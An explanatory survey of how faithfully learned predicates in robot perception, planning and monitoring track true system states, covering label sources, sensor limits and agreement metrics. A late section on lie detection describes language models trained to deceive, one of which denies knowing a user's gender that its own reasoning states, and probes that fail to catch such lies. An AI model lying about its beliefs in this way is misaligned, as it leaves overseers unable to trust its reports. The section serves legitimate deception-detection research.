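# Evaluating whether learned predicates faithfully represent ground-truth system states

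## What is a learned predicate, and what would make it faithful?

A learned predicate is a trained model that answers a yes-or-no question about the state of a system at one moment. Engineers use such models when the raw output of a machine's cameras or other sensors is too large and complex for a simple rule to interpret. For example, a robot arm clearing a table may need a model to determine whether it is holding the object in front of it. The true answer depends on where the fingers and the object are and which surfaces press against each other. The robot's software can't observe this directly, so the model infers "true" or "false" from an image. Other software then treats the model's answer as fact. A monitor raises an alarm when "holding" turns false too early, a planner uses the answer to choose the next movement, and a training program uses it to assign a reward. The predicate is faithful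 if it outputs "true" in exactly those states in which the arm is holding the object.

### From the state of the arm to an answer

Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, set out the steps between the world and the answer. Their subject is a language for writing requirements over encoded sensor data, but the chain they describe fits most learned predicates that work from images. It begins with the ground-truth state s, meaning the actual positions and contacts. An observation function φ_obs maps s to whatever the sensor delivers, such as a camera image. An encoder ψ_enc, usually a neural network that someone else has already trained on a large collection of images, maps the image to an embedding z, which is a list of numbers (3,840 of them in one of the paper's experiments). Together the two functions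 make up the representation map:

η(s) = ψ_enc(φ_obs(s))

The predicate computes true or false from η(s) alone. A run of the system, s₀, s₁, s₂, …, becomes a sequence of embeddings, z₀, z₁, z₂, …, which the paper calls a trace.

Each step can lose information the predicate needs. A camera behind the gripper may not show whether the fingers touch the block, and an encoder may preserve the colour of the tablecloth but lose a two-millimetre gap between the fingers and the block. If two states, one with the block in the grip and one without, have the same embedding, the predicate gives the same answer for both and is wrong about one of them, no matter how its last step is designed.

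### Classifiers, distances and questions

Most predicates in robotics take objects as arguments. *From Pixels to Predicates* (Athalye, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes a predicate as a name, an ordered list of arguments and a classifier function that returns true or false. For example, Holding(spot, apple) is true if the robot Spot is holding the apple. The name is for human readers and the function alone determines the answer, so a predicate's name can differ from what its function actually tests.

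The function may be a classifier trained for the purpose. The network of Migimatsu and Bohg (2021), in *Grounding Predicates through Actions*, takes an image and boxes drawn around the relevant objects, and returns a probability for each of 35 predicates, which the system then converts to true or false. The order of the boxes matters, since "the spoon is in the cup" and "the cup is in the spoon" are different claims. Labelling training examples by hand is slow, so Migimatsu and Bohg infer predicate labels from the action label on each video. If a video is labelled "picking up a cup from the table", the hand should be empty at the start and holding the cup at the end. By their rough estimate, labelling 132,853 videos this way took four working days, compared with 690 for the equivalent labels by hand. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation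 Models*, use a language model to propose which actions make a predicate true or false. They then train the classifier on features from a pretrained vision model, and feed its training loss back to the language model so that it can revise the proposal.

An embedding predicate needs no classifier for the concept. The engineer supplies reference images that show it, and the predicate measures how far the current image lies from them. Formally, Kapoor and colleagues define it by five ingredients: a set of target embeddings, a distance function d, a threshold ε, a comparison such as ≤, and a rule a for combining several distances into one. For an embedding z the combined distance is

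δ(z) = a{ d(z, g) : g is a target embedding }

and the predicate is true if δ(z) ≤ ε. If the rule is "take the minimum", one nearby reference image is enough. If it is "take the maximum", the current image has to be close to all of them. The approach bets that an encoder places scenes with the same meaning near one another. The paper is candid that nothing guarantees this, and that somebody still has to choose ε.

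The newest option is to ask a vision-language model, which takes images and text and replies in text, whether a predicate holds. *ViPlan* (Merler, Dainese and colleagues, 2025) uses a fixed template to turn the formal expression (holding bowl) into "Is the agent holding a bowl?" and sends the question to the model with the current picture. Athalye and colleagues let the model reply "true", "false" or "unknown", and count "unknown" as false. If something blocks the view of the gripper, Holding(spot, apple) and HandEmpty(spot) can therefore both come out false, even though one of them must be true when the apple is the only object within reach. After the first step, their prompt also contains the previous image, the previous answers and the action in between, so an earlier mistake may influence a later answer.

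### What depends on the answers

A runtime monitor checks a requirement while the system operates and raises an alert when the system violates it. The requirement might be that a gripper holding an object does not drop it before reaching the deposit box. If the predicate "holding" is wrong, the monitor either misses a real drop or raises a false alert.

Planners depend on predicates more heavily. A symbolic planner searches for a sequence of actions, each with preconditions (the hand is empty) and effects (the hand holds the cup), and it needs the predicates' truth values to determine the current state. In the robot demonstration by Migimatsu and Bohg, a user enters the goal in(banana, drawer), the classifier predicts which predicates are true in the scene, and the planner revises its plan. This loop runs ten times a second, so the robot can respond when a drawer fails to open.

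Wrong predicate answers can make a planner fail, as the benchmark of Merler and colleagues shows. A vision-language model checks the preconditions before each action and the effects after it. An episode can require up to 120 predicate answers, and a single wrong one can corrupt the planner's record of the world's state and prevent it from finishing. Systems of this kind solved 46% of tasks in a world of coloured blocks in plain view, but only 5% in a simulated household, where much is out of sight and predicates such as "next to" and "reachable" are harder to judge. Models that chose actions directly, without a symbolic planner, solved 9% of the block tasks and 34% of the household tasks. A precondition wrongly judged false left the planner at a dead end, while one wrongly judged true led it to attempt the same impossible action repeatedly. Athalye and colleagues traced every failure of their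 own system on a real robot to a wrong predicate value at test time.

In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, predicates can determine when the agent is rewarded. A reward machine is a small finite-state machine that gives a reward when certain events happen in a certain order. In an example from Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, an agent on a grid earns 1 point for visiting the coffee machine and then the office. The agent's current position doesn't show whether it has earned the point, so the reward machine tracks whether it has already visited the coffee machine. To do this, it uses a labelling function, which reports events such as "at the coffee machine". If the function reports that event when it hasn't happened, the reward machine advances to the next state, and if it controls the reward,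 the agent can earn the point at the office without visiting the coffee machine. Most earlier methods for learning reward machines assumed perfect labels. Parac and colleagues point out that real labels are noisy and that errors in them lead to learning the wrong machine. Their method uses probabilities of events instead.

### Always, eventually, until

Requirements such as "do not drop it before the box" concern a run and not a moment. Temporal logic expresses them with a few operators that combine predicates over time:

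- "Always p", written **G** p, holds if p is true at every step.
- "Eventually p", written **F** p, holds if p is true at some step.
- "p until q", written p **U** q, holds if q is true at some step and p is true at every step before it.

The last operator is enough to define the other two. "Eventually p" is the same as "true until p", and "always p" means that "not p" never happens: **G** p = ¬**F**¬p.

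In this example, an arm carries a block to a box in a run of five steps. Here h means "the gripper holds the block" and b means "the block is in the box". A monitor that works during the run has access only to the steps so far, so the lower rows give its prefix verdict, the verdict on the run up to that step.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h | true | true | true | false | false |
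| b | false | false | false | true | true |
| **G** h so far | true | true | true | false | false |
| **F** b so far | false | false | false | true | true |
| h **U** b so far | false | false | false | true | true |

"Always holding" fails at step 3, when the gripper lets go. "Holding until in the box" succeeds at that step, because h was true at steps 0, 1 and 2 and doesn't have to be true at step 3. If the gripper instead slips at step 2 and the block then slides into the box, "eventually in the box" is still true, but "holding until in the box" is false. "Holding until in the box" is also false if the arm holds the block forever and b never becomes true.

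The word "false" has two meanings in the lower rows. Once "always" becomes false, it stays false, but "eventually" is false at step 2 only because its condition has not held yet.

### An embedding predicate at work

Kapoor and colleagues give a small numerical example. Their reference images show an object that the gripper has not grasped, so "true" means "not grasped". The margin is the threshold, 0.409, minus the straight-line distance to the nearest reference image, and the predicate is false when the margin is negative. The requirement is "always not grasped" over four consecutive timesteps.

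| Timestep | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.327 | 0.374 | 0.403 | 0.427 |
| Margin | 0.082 | 0.035 | 0.006 | −0.018 |
| "Not grasped" | true | true | true | false |
| "Always not grasped" so far | true | true | true | false |

(The paper gives the last margin as −0.019, presumably from unrounded distances.) For an "always" requirement, a run's margin is the smallest margin at any step, here −0.018, and the requirement fails at timestep 15. The camera frame for that timestep shows that the gripper has grasped the object, so the monitor is right.

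It is right only by a small margin, though. With a threshold of 0.43, all four steps would have passed, and the monitor would have reported "not grasped" with the object in the gripper. Somebody has to look at the arm to know which threshold is correct, because the four distances alone don't determine it.

### Semantic correspondence and semantic correctness

Kapoor and colleagues formalize this comparison with the real arm. Let ω be a specification over true states, such as "the gripper never grasps the object", and let φ be its counterpart over embeddings. Then φ *corresponds semantically* to ω if, for every finite prefix s₀, …, s_t of an execution, the embeddings η(s₀), …, η(s_t) satisfy φ exactly when the states s₀, …, s_t satisfy ω. A single predicate is the simplest specification, so for "holding" the definition requires the predicate to be true in all states where the arm holds the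 object and in no others, which is faithfulness as described at the start.

A second definition concerns the monitor, the program that outputs +1 or −1 after each step. A ground-truth monitor does this using the true states. If φ corresponds semantically to ω, a monitor for φ is *semantically correct* when its outputs match those of the ground-truth monitor on every prefix.

The second definition presupposes the first and adds little to it. If φ already agrees with ω everywhere, a monitor can only go wrong by miscalculating φ. The paper's own rules allow this in an edge case, because the monitor outputs +1 whenever the margin is zero or more, and negating a predicate flips the sign of its margin. At a distance of exactly 0.409, "not grasped" is true and its negation is false, but both have margin zero, so the monitor outputs +1 for both. This will almost never matter with real measurements.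 The hard empirical question is whether φ agrees with ω.

The paper also gives a much weaker, informal definition of correspondence, in which two specifications "are intended to capture the same behavioral property". Two specifications can meet this definition even if the encoder confuses a grasped block with one that only sits between the fingers. The informal definition therefore leaves correctness to be tested, whereas under the formal one, correspondence must be tested and correctness follows from it. The formal definition is more useful because a test can show that correspondence does not hold.

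It can also fail very easily, because both definitions demand equality on every possible run, and an arm that moves through continuous space has infinitely many. A test covers a finite number, so agreement only supports the equality, mainly for runs like those tested, while a single disagreement between the predicate and the true state refutes it. In the paper's simplest experiment, with 100 runs of a simulated car, the predicate for reaching a goal matched the car's true position on 98.6% of frames. Under the literal definition, the other 1.4% refute semantic correspondence. The paper nevertheless uses "strong semantic correctness" to mean a high degree of agreement. That is a sensible goal for a camera-based monitor, but it differs from the property in the definition, and a percentage does not show which frames were wrong or how much those errors mattered.

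### Useful for planning, whatever the name

Much of the research on learned predicates aims instead to make planning fast and successful. In *Predicate Invention for Bilevel Planning*, Silver, Chitnis and colleagues (2022) give a block-stacking robot two predicates, "on" and "on the table", and let an algorithm add more from a stock of simple conditions on the objects' measured features. In each round, the algorithm adds the candidate that most reduces an estimate of planning time. With only the first two predicates, the robot plans to stack blocks it has not picked up. One new predicate rules out such plans, another rules out grabbing a block from underneath a second one, and a third rules out holding two blocks at once. The new predicates are labelled P1 to P4, but people who read them afterwards recognise them as "holding", "not holding", "hand empty" and "nothing above".

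The learned predicates work well for planning. Planning with them solved 98.4% of new block-stacking tasks, against 98.6% with hand-designed predicates, and in a simpler pick-and-place problem they made planning 7.5 times as fast. Part of that speedup came from predicates the human designers had not included, such as "this block is not on any target". But these names are interpretations added after the predicates were learned, and the planning score does not test whether they are accurate.

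Li, Silver and colleagues (2025) warn in *Bilevel Learning for Bilevel Planning* that human labels do not guarantee abstractions that help a planner, and one of their comparisons seems to support this. They trained one set of neural predicates on the correct list of which actions make each predicate true or false, and let their algorithm invent the other set. On new block-stacking tasks, the planner succeeded 62.8% of the time with the first set and 82.0% with the invented one. This does not show that accurate predicates hurt planning, since a planner that the researchers had engineered by hand solved all of these tasks.

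More recent systems choose predicates in much the same way. In *ExoPredicator* (2025), a language model proposes candidates, and the system favours sets that let the planner find plans similar to successful demonstrations with less computation. Wang and colleagues also score candidates by their usefulness in planning. Such scores do depend to some extent on the predicates' truth values. Athalye and colleagues note that when the candidates include near-synonyms such as NextTo and Touching, their procedure picks those that the vision-language model labels most accurately and that matter for planning.

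However, a predicate that misrepresents the state in a consistent way can survive this kind of selection. For example, a Touching predicate might be true whenever two objects are within a hand's breadth of each other. If the plans only need objects to be close together, it will score well. But in a monitor for "the arm never touches the glass", it would set off a false alert every time the arm passed close to the glass.

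## Where does the ground truth come from, and can the sensors reveal it?

An evaluator checks whether a Touching predicate detects touching by comparing its output at every timestep with a reference label, a "true" or "false" that is taken as correct. The agreement score therefore measures the predicate against the labels, not directly against the world. The labels may come from a simulator, a sensor on the robot, a person, the definition of an action or another model, and each source introduces its own kind of error.

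### Labels from a simulator

A simulator stores the exact position of every object, so its labels contain no measurement error, but someone still has to write the rule that turns positions into "true" or "false". In Kapoor and colleagues' simulated car experiment, the car has reached the top-right goal when it is within 0.25 of (0.8, 0.8). At a distance of 0.26 the label is "false", so a predicate that outputs "true" there counts as wrong, even though the picture looks almost the same as it does at 0.25.

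The rule itself can contain a mistake. The paper appears to print the same formula, |p − (0.8, 0.8)| < 0.25, for the top-right goal A and the top-left goal B, but B's first coordinate should presumably be −0.8. Most likely the minus sign is missing only from the write-up, and the code is correct. If the code did use the printed formula, "reach A, then B" would hold on every run that reaches A, and the labels would not depend on order. A simple precaution is to run the reference specification on a few trajectories with known answers. For example, a run that visits only the top-right corner should fail "A, then B".

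Some simulator labels depend on more than the scene. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, study filters that judge from a robot's encoded observations whether a planned action is safe. They label an action hazardous if a fixed backup controller, taking over afterwards, fails to bring the robot to safety. With a better backup controller, some of these actions would be labelled safe in the same scene, so "recoverable by this controller" would be a more accurate name for the predicate than "safe".

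### Labels from the gripper

A real robot has no stored state to look up. For their real-world test, Kapoor and colleagues used DROID, a large collection of recorded robot-arm demonstrations that doesn't mark the phases of a task. They derived the labels from the gripper's own position reading, which rises as the fingers close:

- "Hold" is true if the reading is above 0.5.
- "Release" is true if the reading is below 0.15 and "hold" was true at some earlier timestep.

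A run counts as a pick-and-place if "hold" is true at some timestep and "release" is true at a later one. Where the researchers could not identify the phase of a task from the reading, they labelled the videos by hand. The following cases illustrate the rule with invented readings.

| Situation | Reading | "Hold" label | "Release" label | Is the arm holding anything? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, approaching the first object | 0.0 | false | false | no |
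| Closed on a small block | 0.7 | true | false | yes |
| Closed on nothing | 1.0 | true | false | no |
| Closed on a wide box | 0.4 | false | false | yes |
| Open again after any "hold" | 0.0 | false | true | no |

Under these labels, an arm that misses the cup, closes on air and opens again therefore counts as having completed a pick-and-place. A box wide enough to stop the fingers early causes the opposite error, where a real grasp is not labeled as one. Both errors may be rare in DROID, since people who demonstrate a task mostly succeed in grasping the object. But a monitor should catch failed grasps, and these labels are wrong for them. A touch sensor in the fingertips, or a person checking a sample of the videos, would expose the problem.

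### Labels from people, actions and other models

A person can see whether a cup is between the fingers if nothing blocks the view. People are less reliable about timing, because "holding" could begin at first contact or when the cup leaves the table. They are also slow. Migimatsu and Bohg estimate that an experienced worker needs ten minutes per video to fill in 151 true-or-false values, which comes to about 2,760 eight-hour days for their dataset.

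Inferring labels from the action in each video gives only about 37 of the 151 state values on average. For example, the definition of "pick up the cup" doesn't specify whether a door is open, so that value stays unknown. The labels also apply only to the images before and after the action, and they are wrong if the action failed or its definition is mistaken. The real videos have no complete labels to check the classifier against.

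Migimatsu and Bohg measured how much missing labels reduce a classifier's performance in a simulated grid world. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms. With 10,000 training examples, a classifier trained on partial labels scored 0.96 against the complete ground-truth labels, compared with 1.00 for one trained on full labels. With 100,000 examples, the gap disappeared. However, they generated the grid-world images from the action definitions, so every action had exactly its stated effects and the experiment didn't test wrong labels.

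Another model can label images at almost no cost, but its mistakes are then treated as ground truth. *SkillWrapper* (Yang, Hedegaard et al., 2025) compared two vision-language models on five images of a robot arm. GPT-5 judged "the gripper is empty" correctly in 60% of the images, and Qwen3-VL did so in all of them. If GPT-5 had supplied the labels, Qwen3-VL's correct answers would have scored only 60%. If two models make the same mistakes, comparing their answers won't reveal them.

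### Predicates that a model invents

Yang and colleagues' SkillWrapper starts with no predicates. When a skill succeeds once and fails another time, and the current predicates can't explain the difference, the system prompts a model to propose a new predicate. The model also classifies the new predicate as true or false from images. No dataset has labels for predicates invented during the experiment, so the researchers checked the model's classifications against the images by hand. They counted a predicate as correct in an image only if the model classified it correctly for every combination of objects it could apply to.

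The checker also has to decide what a predicate's name means. The model invented a predicate called "mug_full" and described it as requiring the contents to reach the inner rim. A human expert wrote "container_filled" for the same robot, which requires only that something is inside. For a half-full mug, the first is false and the second is true. The planner can use either, because pouring changes both from false to true. But a checker who reads "full" loosely would label a half-full mug differently from one who follows the description. Yang and colleagues report no agreement between annotators for this check, so the size of the problem is unknown. It would help to write down the borderline cases first and to label the images without seeing the model's answers.

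Some errors can be detected without labels. SkillWrapper invented both "Closed" and "LidOff" for a jar, and if both are classified as true of the same jar, at least one classification is wrong. But passing such a consistency test is weak evidence of accuracy. On the other robot, "gripper_empty" and "holding" mostly failed together, apparently because the held sponge had nearly the same colour as the background. A model that overlooks the sponge will classify "gripper_empty" as true and "holding" as false, which is consistent even though both are wrong.

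### What wrong labels do to a score

If a share e of the labels is wrong, a perfect predicate matches only the correct labels, so its agreement is 1 − e, or 95% when 5% of the labels are wrong.

For an imperfect predicate with true error rate r, assume that its mistakes are independent of the label's mistakes. The two match when both are right or both are wrong, so the agreement A is

A = (1 − r)(1 − e) + re

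Solving for the true error rate gives r = (1 − e − A) / (1 − 2e). With e = 5% and a measured agreement of A = 90%, the predicate is wrong on about 5.6% of timesteps, rather than the 10% implied by the score.

But errors are often not independent, and a bad predicate can then outscore a perfect one. If the gripper rule labels 1,000 timesteps and is wrong only at the 40 where the gripper has closed on nothing, a perfect "holding" predicate scores 96%. A predicate that only detects closed fingers makes the same 40 mistakes as the labels and scores 100%. The limit 1 − e therefore applies to a perfect predicate, and a score above it suggests that the predicate has learned the errors in the labels.

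A small e can also make a large share of the positive labels wrong if the property is rare. If an object falls at 20 of 1,000 timesteps and the labels wrongly add another 20, only 2% of all labels are wrong, but half of the "falling" labels are wrong.

To estimate e, two people can label the same timesteps without consulting each other. When they disagree about a true-or-false question, exactly one of them is wrong. If D is the share of timesteps on which they disagree, then

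average error rate = D/2 + share of timesteps on which both are wrong

Half the disagreement rate is thus a lower bound on the average error, with no further assumptions. The remaining term is the rate at which both people are wrong, which comparing their labels can't measure. If both have the same error rate e and err independently, this term equals e², and the disagreement rate is D = 2e(1 − e). A 9.5% disagreement rate then implies a 5% error rate. If both are watching a video in which the robot's arm hides the cup, they will probably make the same mistakes, which would make the true error rate higher than 5%.

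Repeated labelling also reduces the error. If each label is wrong with probability e, a majority vote of three independent labels is wrong with probability 3e² − 2e³, which lowers a 5% error rate to about 0.7%. Voting doesn't remove mistakes that all the labels share. Running the gripper rule again returns identical labels, so only a different source can reveal its errors. If a person checks 200 timesteps from many different runs and finds 10 wrong labels, the estimated error rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 9%. It helps to record how many of these errors are only in timing, because a label that starts two frames late is a much smaller problem than one that marks an object as present when it isn't.

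### What the camera cannot show

Even with perfect labels, a predicate can't distinguish states that produce the same observation. When the property is true in a share p of the cases behind that observation, "true" is right with frequency p and "false" with frequency 1 − p, so the best it can do is the larger of the two. Over all observations o, the highest possible accuracy is

Σ P(o) × max{ P(true | o), P(false | o) }

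If 80% of images show whether the property is true and the other 20% look alike, with the property true in 70% of those, the highest accuracy a predicate can reach is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 94%. This limit depends on the test set as well as the camera. If an opaque bottle is full in half of the runs, a predicate can reach only 50% accuracy on "the bottle is full". If the bottle is full in 90% of the runs, a predicate that always answers "true" reaches 90% without any information about the bottle.

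*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) tests such cases on a real robot arm. In one task, the arm holds a pan of wax over a hotplate and has to lift it before the wax exceeds 72°C. The wax is labelled overheated if its average brightness in an infrared camera's image is above 0.75. A simple classifier on the encoded colour images matched this label on 87% of the test data, but its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on overheated and on safe wax, was only 63%. Over 20 trials, a safety controller with only colour images failed to lift the pan in time in 85% of them, while one that also had infrared images lifted it in time in every trial.

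The researchers also estimated how much of the uncertainty about the label each kind of image removes, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Colour images scored 0.22 and infrared images 0.80. The true value for infrared should be 1, because the infrared image completely determines the label by construction. Both scores are lower bounds that depend on how well the classifier uses the encoded image. A better encoder might get more out of the colour images, since overheated wax has often visibly melted.

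In the second task, the arm tilts an opaque bottle that may contain rice. The camera shows a spill well once it has happened, because the label is defined as "more than five grains visibly spilled" in the camera image. But the model with only a camera gave a spill probability below 20% for over half of the movements that caused one. When the model also had a touch sensor on the finger, this happened only once in 50 trials. "Rice has spilled" and "this movement will spill rice" therefore need separate tests.

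More training can help only if the image contains the missing fact. Mootz and colleagues point out that two states with the same observation have the same embedding under every encoder. A second encoder can therefore recover information that the first one lost, but not information that the sensors never recorded. Because two real images almost never produce exactly the same embedding, their test for such losses groups similar embeddings and actions into cells. The "overlap" is the share of safe actions that fall into a cell with at least one hazard. A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no recorded hazard must reject at least this share of the safe actions.

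In their visual navigation task, a separate encoder trained only on safety labels had a lower overlap than the planner's own encoder, and its filter refused fewer safe actions. So the observations contained useful information that the planner's encoder lost. The overlap is useful for comparing encoders at the same cell size, but it does not measure an absolute limit because it depends on that size. Every safe action overlaps with a hazard if there is only one enormous cell, and none does if the cells are tiny.

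Some labels depend on earlier states that a single frame may not show. The "release" label is true only after an earlier "hold", but an open gripper approaching its first object looks much like one that has just let go. Kapoor and colleagues blame this for the many false "release" answers of their predicate, which judges one frame at a time. This can't be the whole explanation, because the predicate matched the labels on 16% of timesteps, while a constant "false" would have matched more than 80%. A simpler design would have the predicate detect only an open gripper and use temporal logic to express the order of events, as "eventually holding, and after that eventually open".

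Memory doesn't always solve the problem, because two whole runs can also produce the same sensor record. Nesterini, Bartocci and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Specifications for Predictive Safety Monitoring*, consider a self-driving car whose safety rule concerns its true distance to other vehicles. A simulator can evaluate the rule, but the car has only its sensors. An ideal monitor would accept a sensor record only if every run that could have produced it is safe, but they reject this as too conservative because it would rule out most records. Instead, they take into account how often each kind of run occurs and assign separate penalties to false alarms and missed violations. If the penalty for a missed violation is high enough, the monitor should raise an alarm even when most runs that could have produced the record are safe and classifying it as safe would be more accurate.

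### Lies, where no instrument records the truth

A thermometer can measure the temperature of the wax, but no comparable instrument exists for a language model's beliefs. Researchers still train predicates for lying. These are often probes, small classifiers that take a language model's activations (the internal numbers it computes while processing text) and return whether its reply is a lie. On a common definition, a lie is a false statement that the speaker believes to be false. Anyone can check whether the statement is false, but researchers have to infer whether the model believes it is.

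The usual substitute is a rule about behaviour. In the data for the lie-detection experiment of *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), a reply counts as a lie if the instructions told the model to deceive and it gave a wrong answer about a statement that it otherwise judges correctly. Like the gripper rule, this is easy to compute and works as long as the usual connection between the behaviour and lying holds. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes cases where it may not. Some prompts seem to change what the model believes, which would make the false answer honest. Others may start a role-play in which the model doesn't intend to mislead anyone. A model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice may have learned only a reflex.

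*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a control experiment in which the researchers inserted replies that stated no value, so the lying label was the same for all of them. The probes could still be used to identify which instruction the model had received. A probe can therefore score well on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions without detecting lies.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (*Did you lie?*, 2026) tried to obtain better labels. They surveyed seven families of models trained to behave deceptively and, for most of them, found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. They then trained 13 models that write out their reasoning before they reply. One model writes in its reasoning that the user is a woman and uses feminine forms when translating the user's words into French, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. Three detectors that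 did not use the written reasoning had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85 on the original models when those were instructed to lie. On the specially trained models, their accuracy fell to between 0.50 and 0.65, where guessing gives 0.50.

These labels are better, but Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that they involve some circularity, since showing that a model holds a hidden belief is already a form of lie detection. The test set can therefore contain only lies that the researchers could already detect. A detector that did read the models' reasoning scored highest, at 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected models whose beliefs were visible in it. The test set excludes models that also keep their beliefs out of their reasoning, so the 0.82 doesn't measure how well the detector would do on them.

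## How is agreement measured at each timestep?

Once every timestep has a reference label, an evaluator can compare the predicate's output with the label for each frame, the camera image from one timestep. Each comparison has one of four outcomes, and a confusion matrix counts how often each occurs. The matrix below covers 1,000 frames of a simulated car for the predicate "the car is in the top-right goal region".

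| | Predicate true | Predicate false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Label true** | 40 true positives (TP) | 8 false negatives (FN) | 48 |
| **Label false** | 6 false positives (FP) | 946 true negatives (TN) | 952 |
| **Total** | 46 | 954 | 1,000 |

These counts are reconstructed from the only four scores that Kapoor and colleagues report for this predicate, which they call "Reach A". The counts reproduce all four scores, but so would other counts in roughly the same proportions.

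### Seven measures from four counts

| Measure | Formula | Value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | (TP + TN) / all frames | 98.6% | How often do predicate and label match? |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.87 | When the predicate is true, how often is the label true? |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.83 | What share of the truly positive frames does the predicate detect? |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.85 | How good are precision and recall together? |
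| Balanced accuracy | ½ [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)] | 0.91 | What would agreement be if true and false labels were equally common? |
| Cohen's kappa | (agreement − c) / (1 − c) | 0.84 | How far does agreement exceed the level c expected by chance? |
| Matthews correlation | (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √[(TP+FP)(TN+FN)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)] | 0.84 | How strongly do outputs and labels correlate? |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. True negatives don't appear in its formula. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives a constructed example in which F1 stays at 0.900 as the number of true negatives rises from 0 to 10,000. F1 also depends on which answer counts as positive. If the car's predicate were "the car is *not* in the goal region", the same 14 errors would give an F1 of 0.99.

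Balanced accuracy gives the 48 true frames as much weight as the 952 false ones, so false positives lower it only slightly when the property is rare. With 48 false positives instead of 6, balanced accuracy would fall only from 0.91 to 0.89, while precision would fall from 0.87 to 0.45. Precision would be more useful for a monitor that stops a machine at every alarm.

Kappa corrects for the matches that would occur if predicate and labels had the same totals but no connection. Here that chance level is

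c = (48 × 46 + 952 × 954) / 1,000² = 0.910

and kappa is (0.986 − 0.910) / (1 − 0.910) = 0.844. The Matthews correlation is (40 × 946 − 6 × 8) / √(46 × 954 × 48 × 952), which is also 0.844. The two are close for an algebraic reason. Both equal TP·TN − FP·FN divided by an average of the same two products, 46 × 952 and 48 × 954. Kappa uses the arithmetic mean and the Matthews correlation the geometric mean, so they differ noticeably only if the predicate is true much more or much less often than the label.

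Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC)*, prefer the Matthews correlation because it is high only when the predicate does well in all four cells. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) points out that an additional error can sometimes raise kappa or the Matthews correlation, which makes them harder to interpret, and finds balanced accuracy and plain agreement easier to read.

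Publishing the four counts is best because a reader can compute every measure from them. Yang and colleagues report only accuracy for each predicate their system invented, and two of the six on one robot scored 60%. That figure doesn't show whether the errors were missed cases or false alarms.

### Frame scores for the simulated car

In the experiment behind the reconstructed table, a controller steers a car around an obstacle in 100 simulated runs. Kapoor and colleagues used 40% of the data to choose the predicates' thresholds and the other 60% to test them. They report three sets of frame scores:

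| Condition | F1 | Precision | Recall | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach A (the goal) | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 98.6% |
| Avoid C (the obstacle zone) | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 96.5% |
| Reach A and avoid C | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 98.6% |

The scores also reveal how common each property is. With agreement A, precision p and recall r, the base rate is

(1 − A) / (1 + r/p − 2r)

This gives about 4.8% for the goal (4.4% to 5.1%, because the printed scores are rounded) and about 7% for the obstacle zone. "True" in the second row must therefore mean that the car is inside the zone, since the opposite reading would implausibly put the car inside it on about 93% of frames.

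The zone predicate makes a different kind of mistake from the goal predicate. Its scores are consistent with about 68 true positives, 4 misses and 31 false alarms per 1,000 frames. Almost a third of its "true" outputs are wrong, but it rarely misses the car in the zone. For an obstacle, false alarms are better than misses, although a car that braked at every alarm would often brake unnecessarily.

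The third row repeats the first because the goal region and the obstacle zone don't overlap. Their radii are 0.25 and 0.5, and their centres are 1.6 apart. A car in the goal region is always outside the zone, so "in A and not in C" has the same labels as "in A". The identical scores suggest that the two learned predicates were almost never true on the same frame, but the row adds no other evidence about how accurate either of them is.

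The paper concludes from these results that embedding predicates "can serve as faithful proxies for state-based propositions", although the goal-region predicate misses one in six of the frames where its proposition is true.

### Choosing a threshold with F1

To choose the distance threshold ε of an embedding predicate, Kapoor and colleagues take the distances and labels from the calibration runs, try every observed distance as a threshold and keep the one with the highest F1. No other values need testing, because the predicate's answers change only when ε passes an observed distance. An invented example with eight frames shows the search:

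| Distance | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | true | true | false | true | false | true | false | false |
| F1 if ε is this distance | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.67 | **0.80** | 0.73 | 0.67 |

The search selects a threshold of 0.50. Agreement alone would not have singled out this value, since thresholds of 0.15, 0.25 and 0.50 all match six of the eight labels. The two errors are both misses at 0.15 and both false alarms at 0.50.

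The top F1 of 0.80 is optimistic because the search picked the threshold that works best on these frames. A fair score requires frames from other runs, since randomly splitting one video puts nearly identical images in both the calibration set and the test set.

Many predicates return a probability instead of a distance, and engineers often cut it at 0.5. Li and Silver (2023), in *Embodied Active Learning of Relational State Abstractions for Bilevel Planning*, train ten small networks for each predicate and count it as true if their average probability exceeds 0.5. This is usually too strict for the best F1. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, show that if the probabilities are accurate, the best threshold is half the best achievable F1. The reason is visible when F1 is written as

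F1 = 2TP / (frames labelled true + frames predicted true)

If the prediction for one more frame switches from "false" to "true", and that frame has probability q of being truly positive, the numerator of F1 grows by 2q on average and the denominator by 1. F1 therefore rises if 2q is greater than the current F1. The best threshold is half the best achievable F1, which is about 0.43 when the best F1 is 0.85 and 0.5 only for a perfect predicate.

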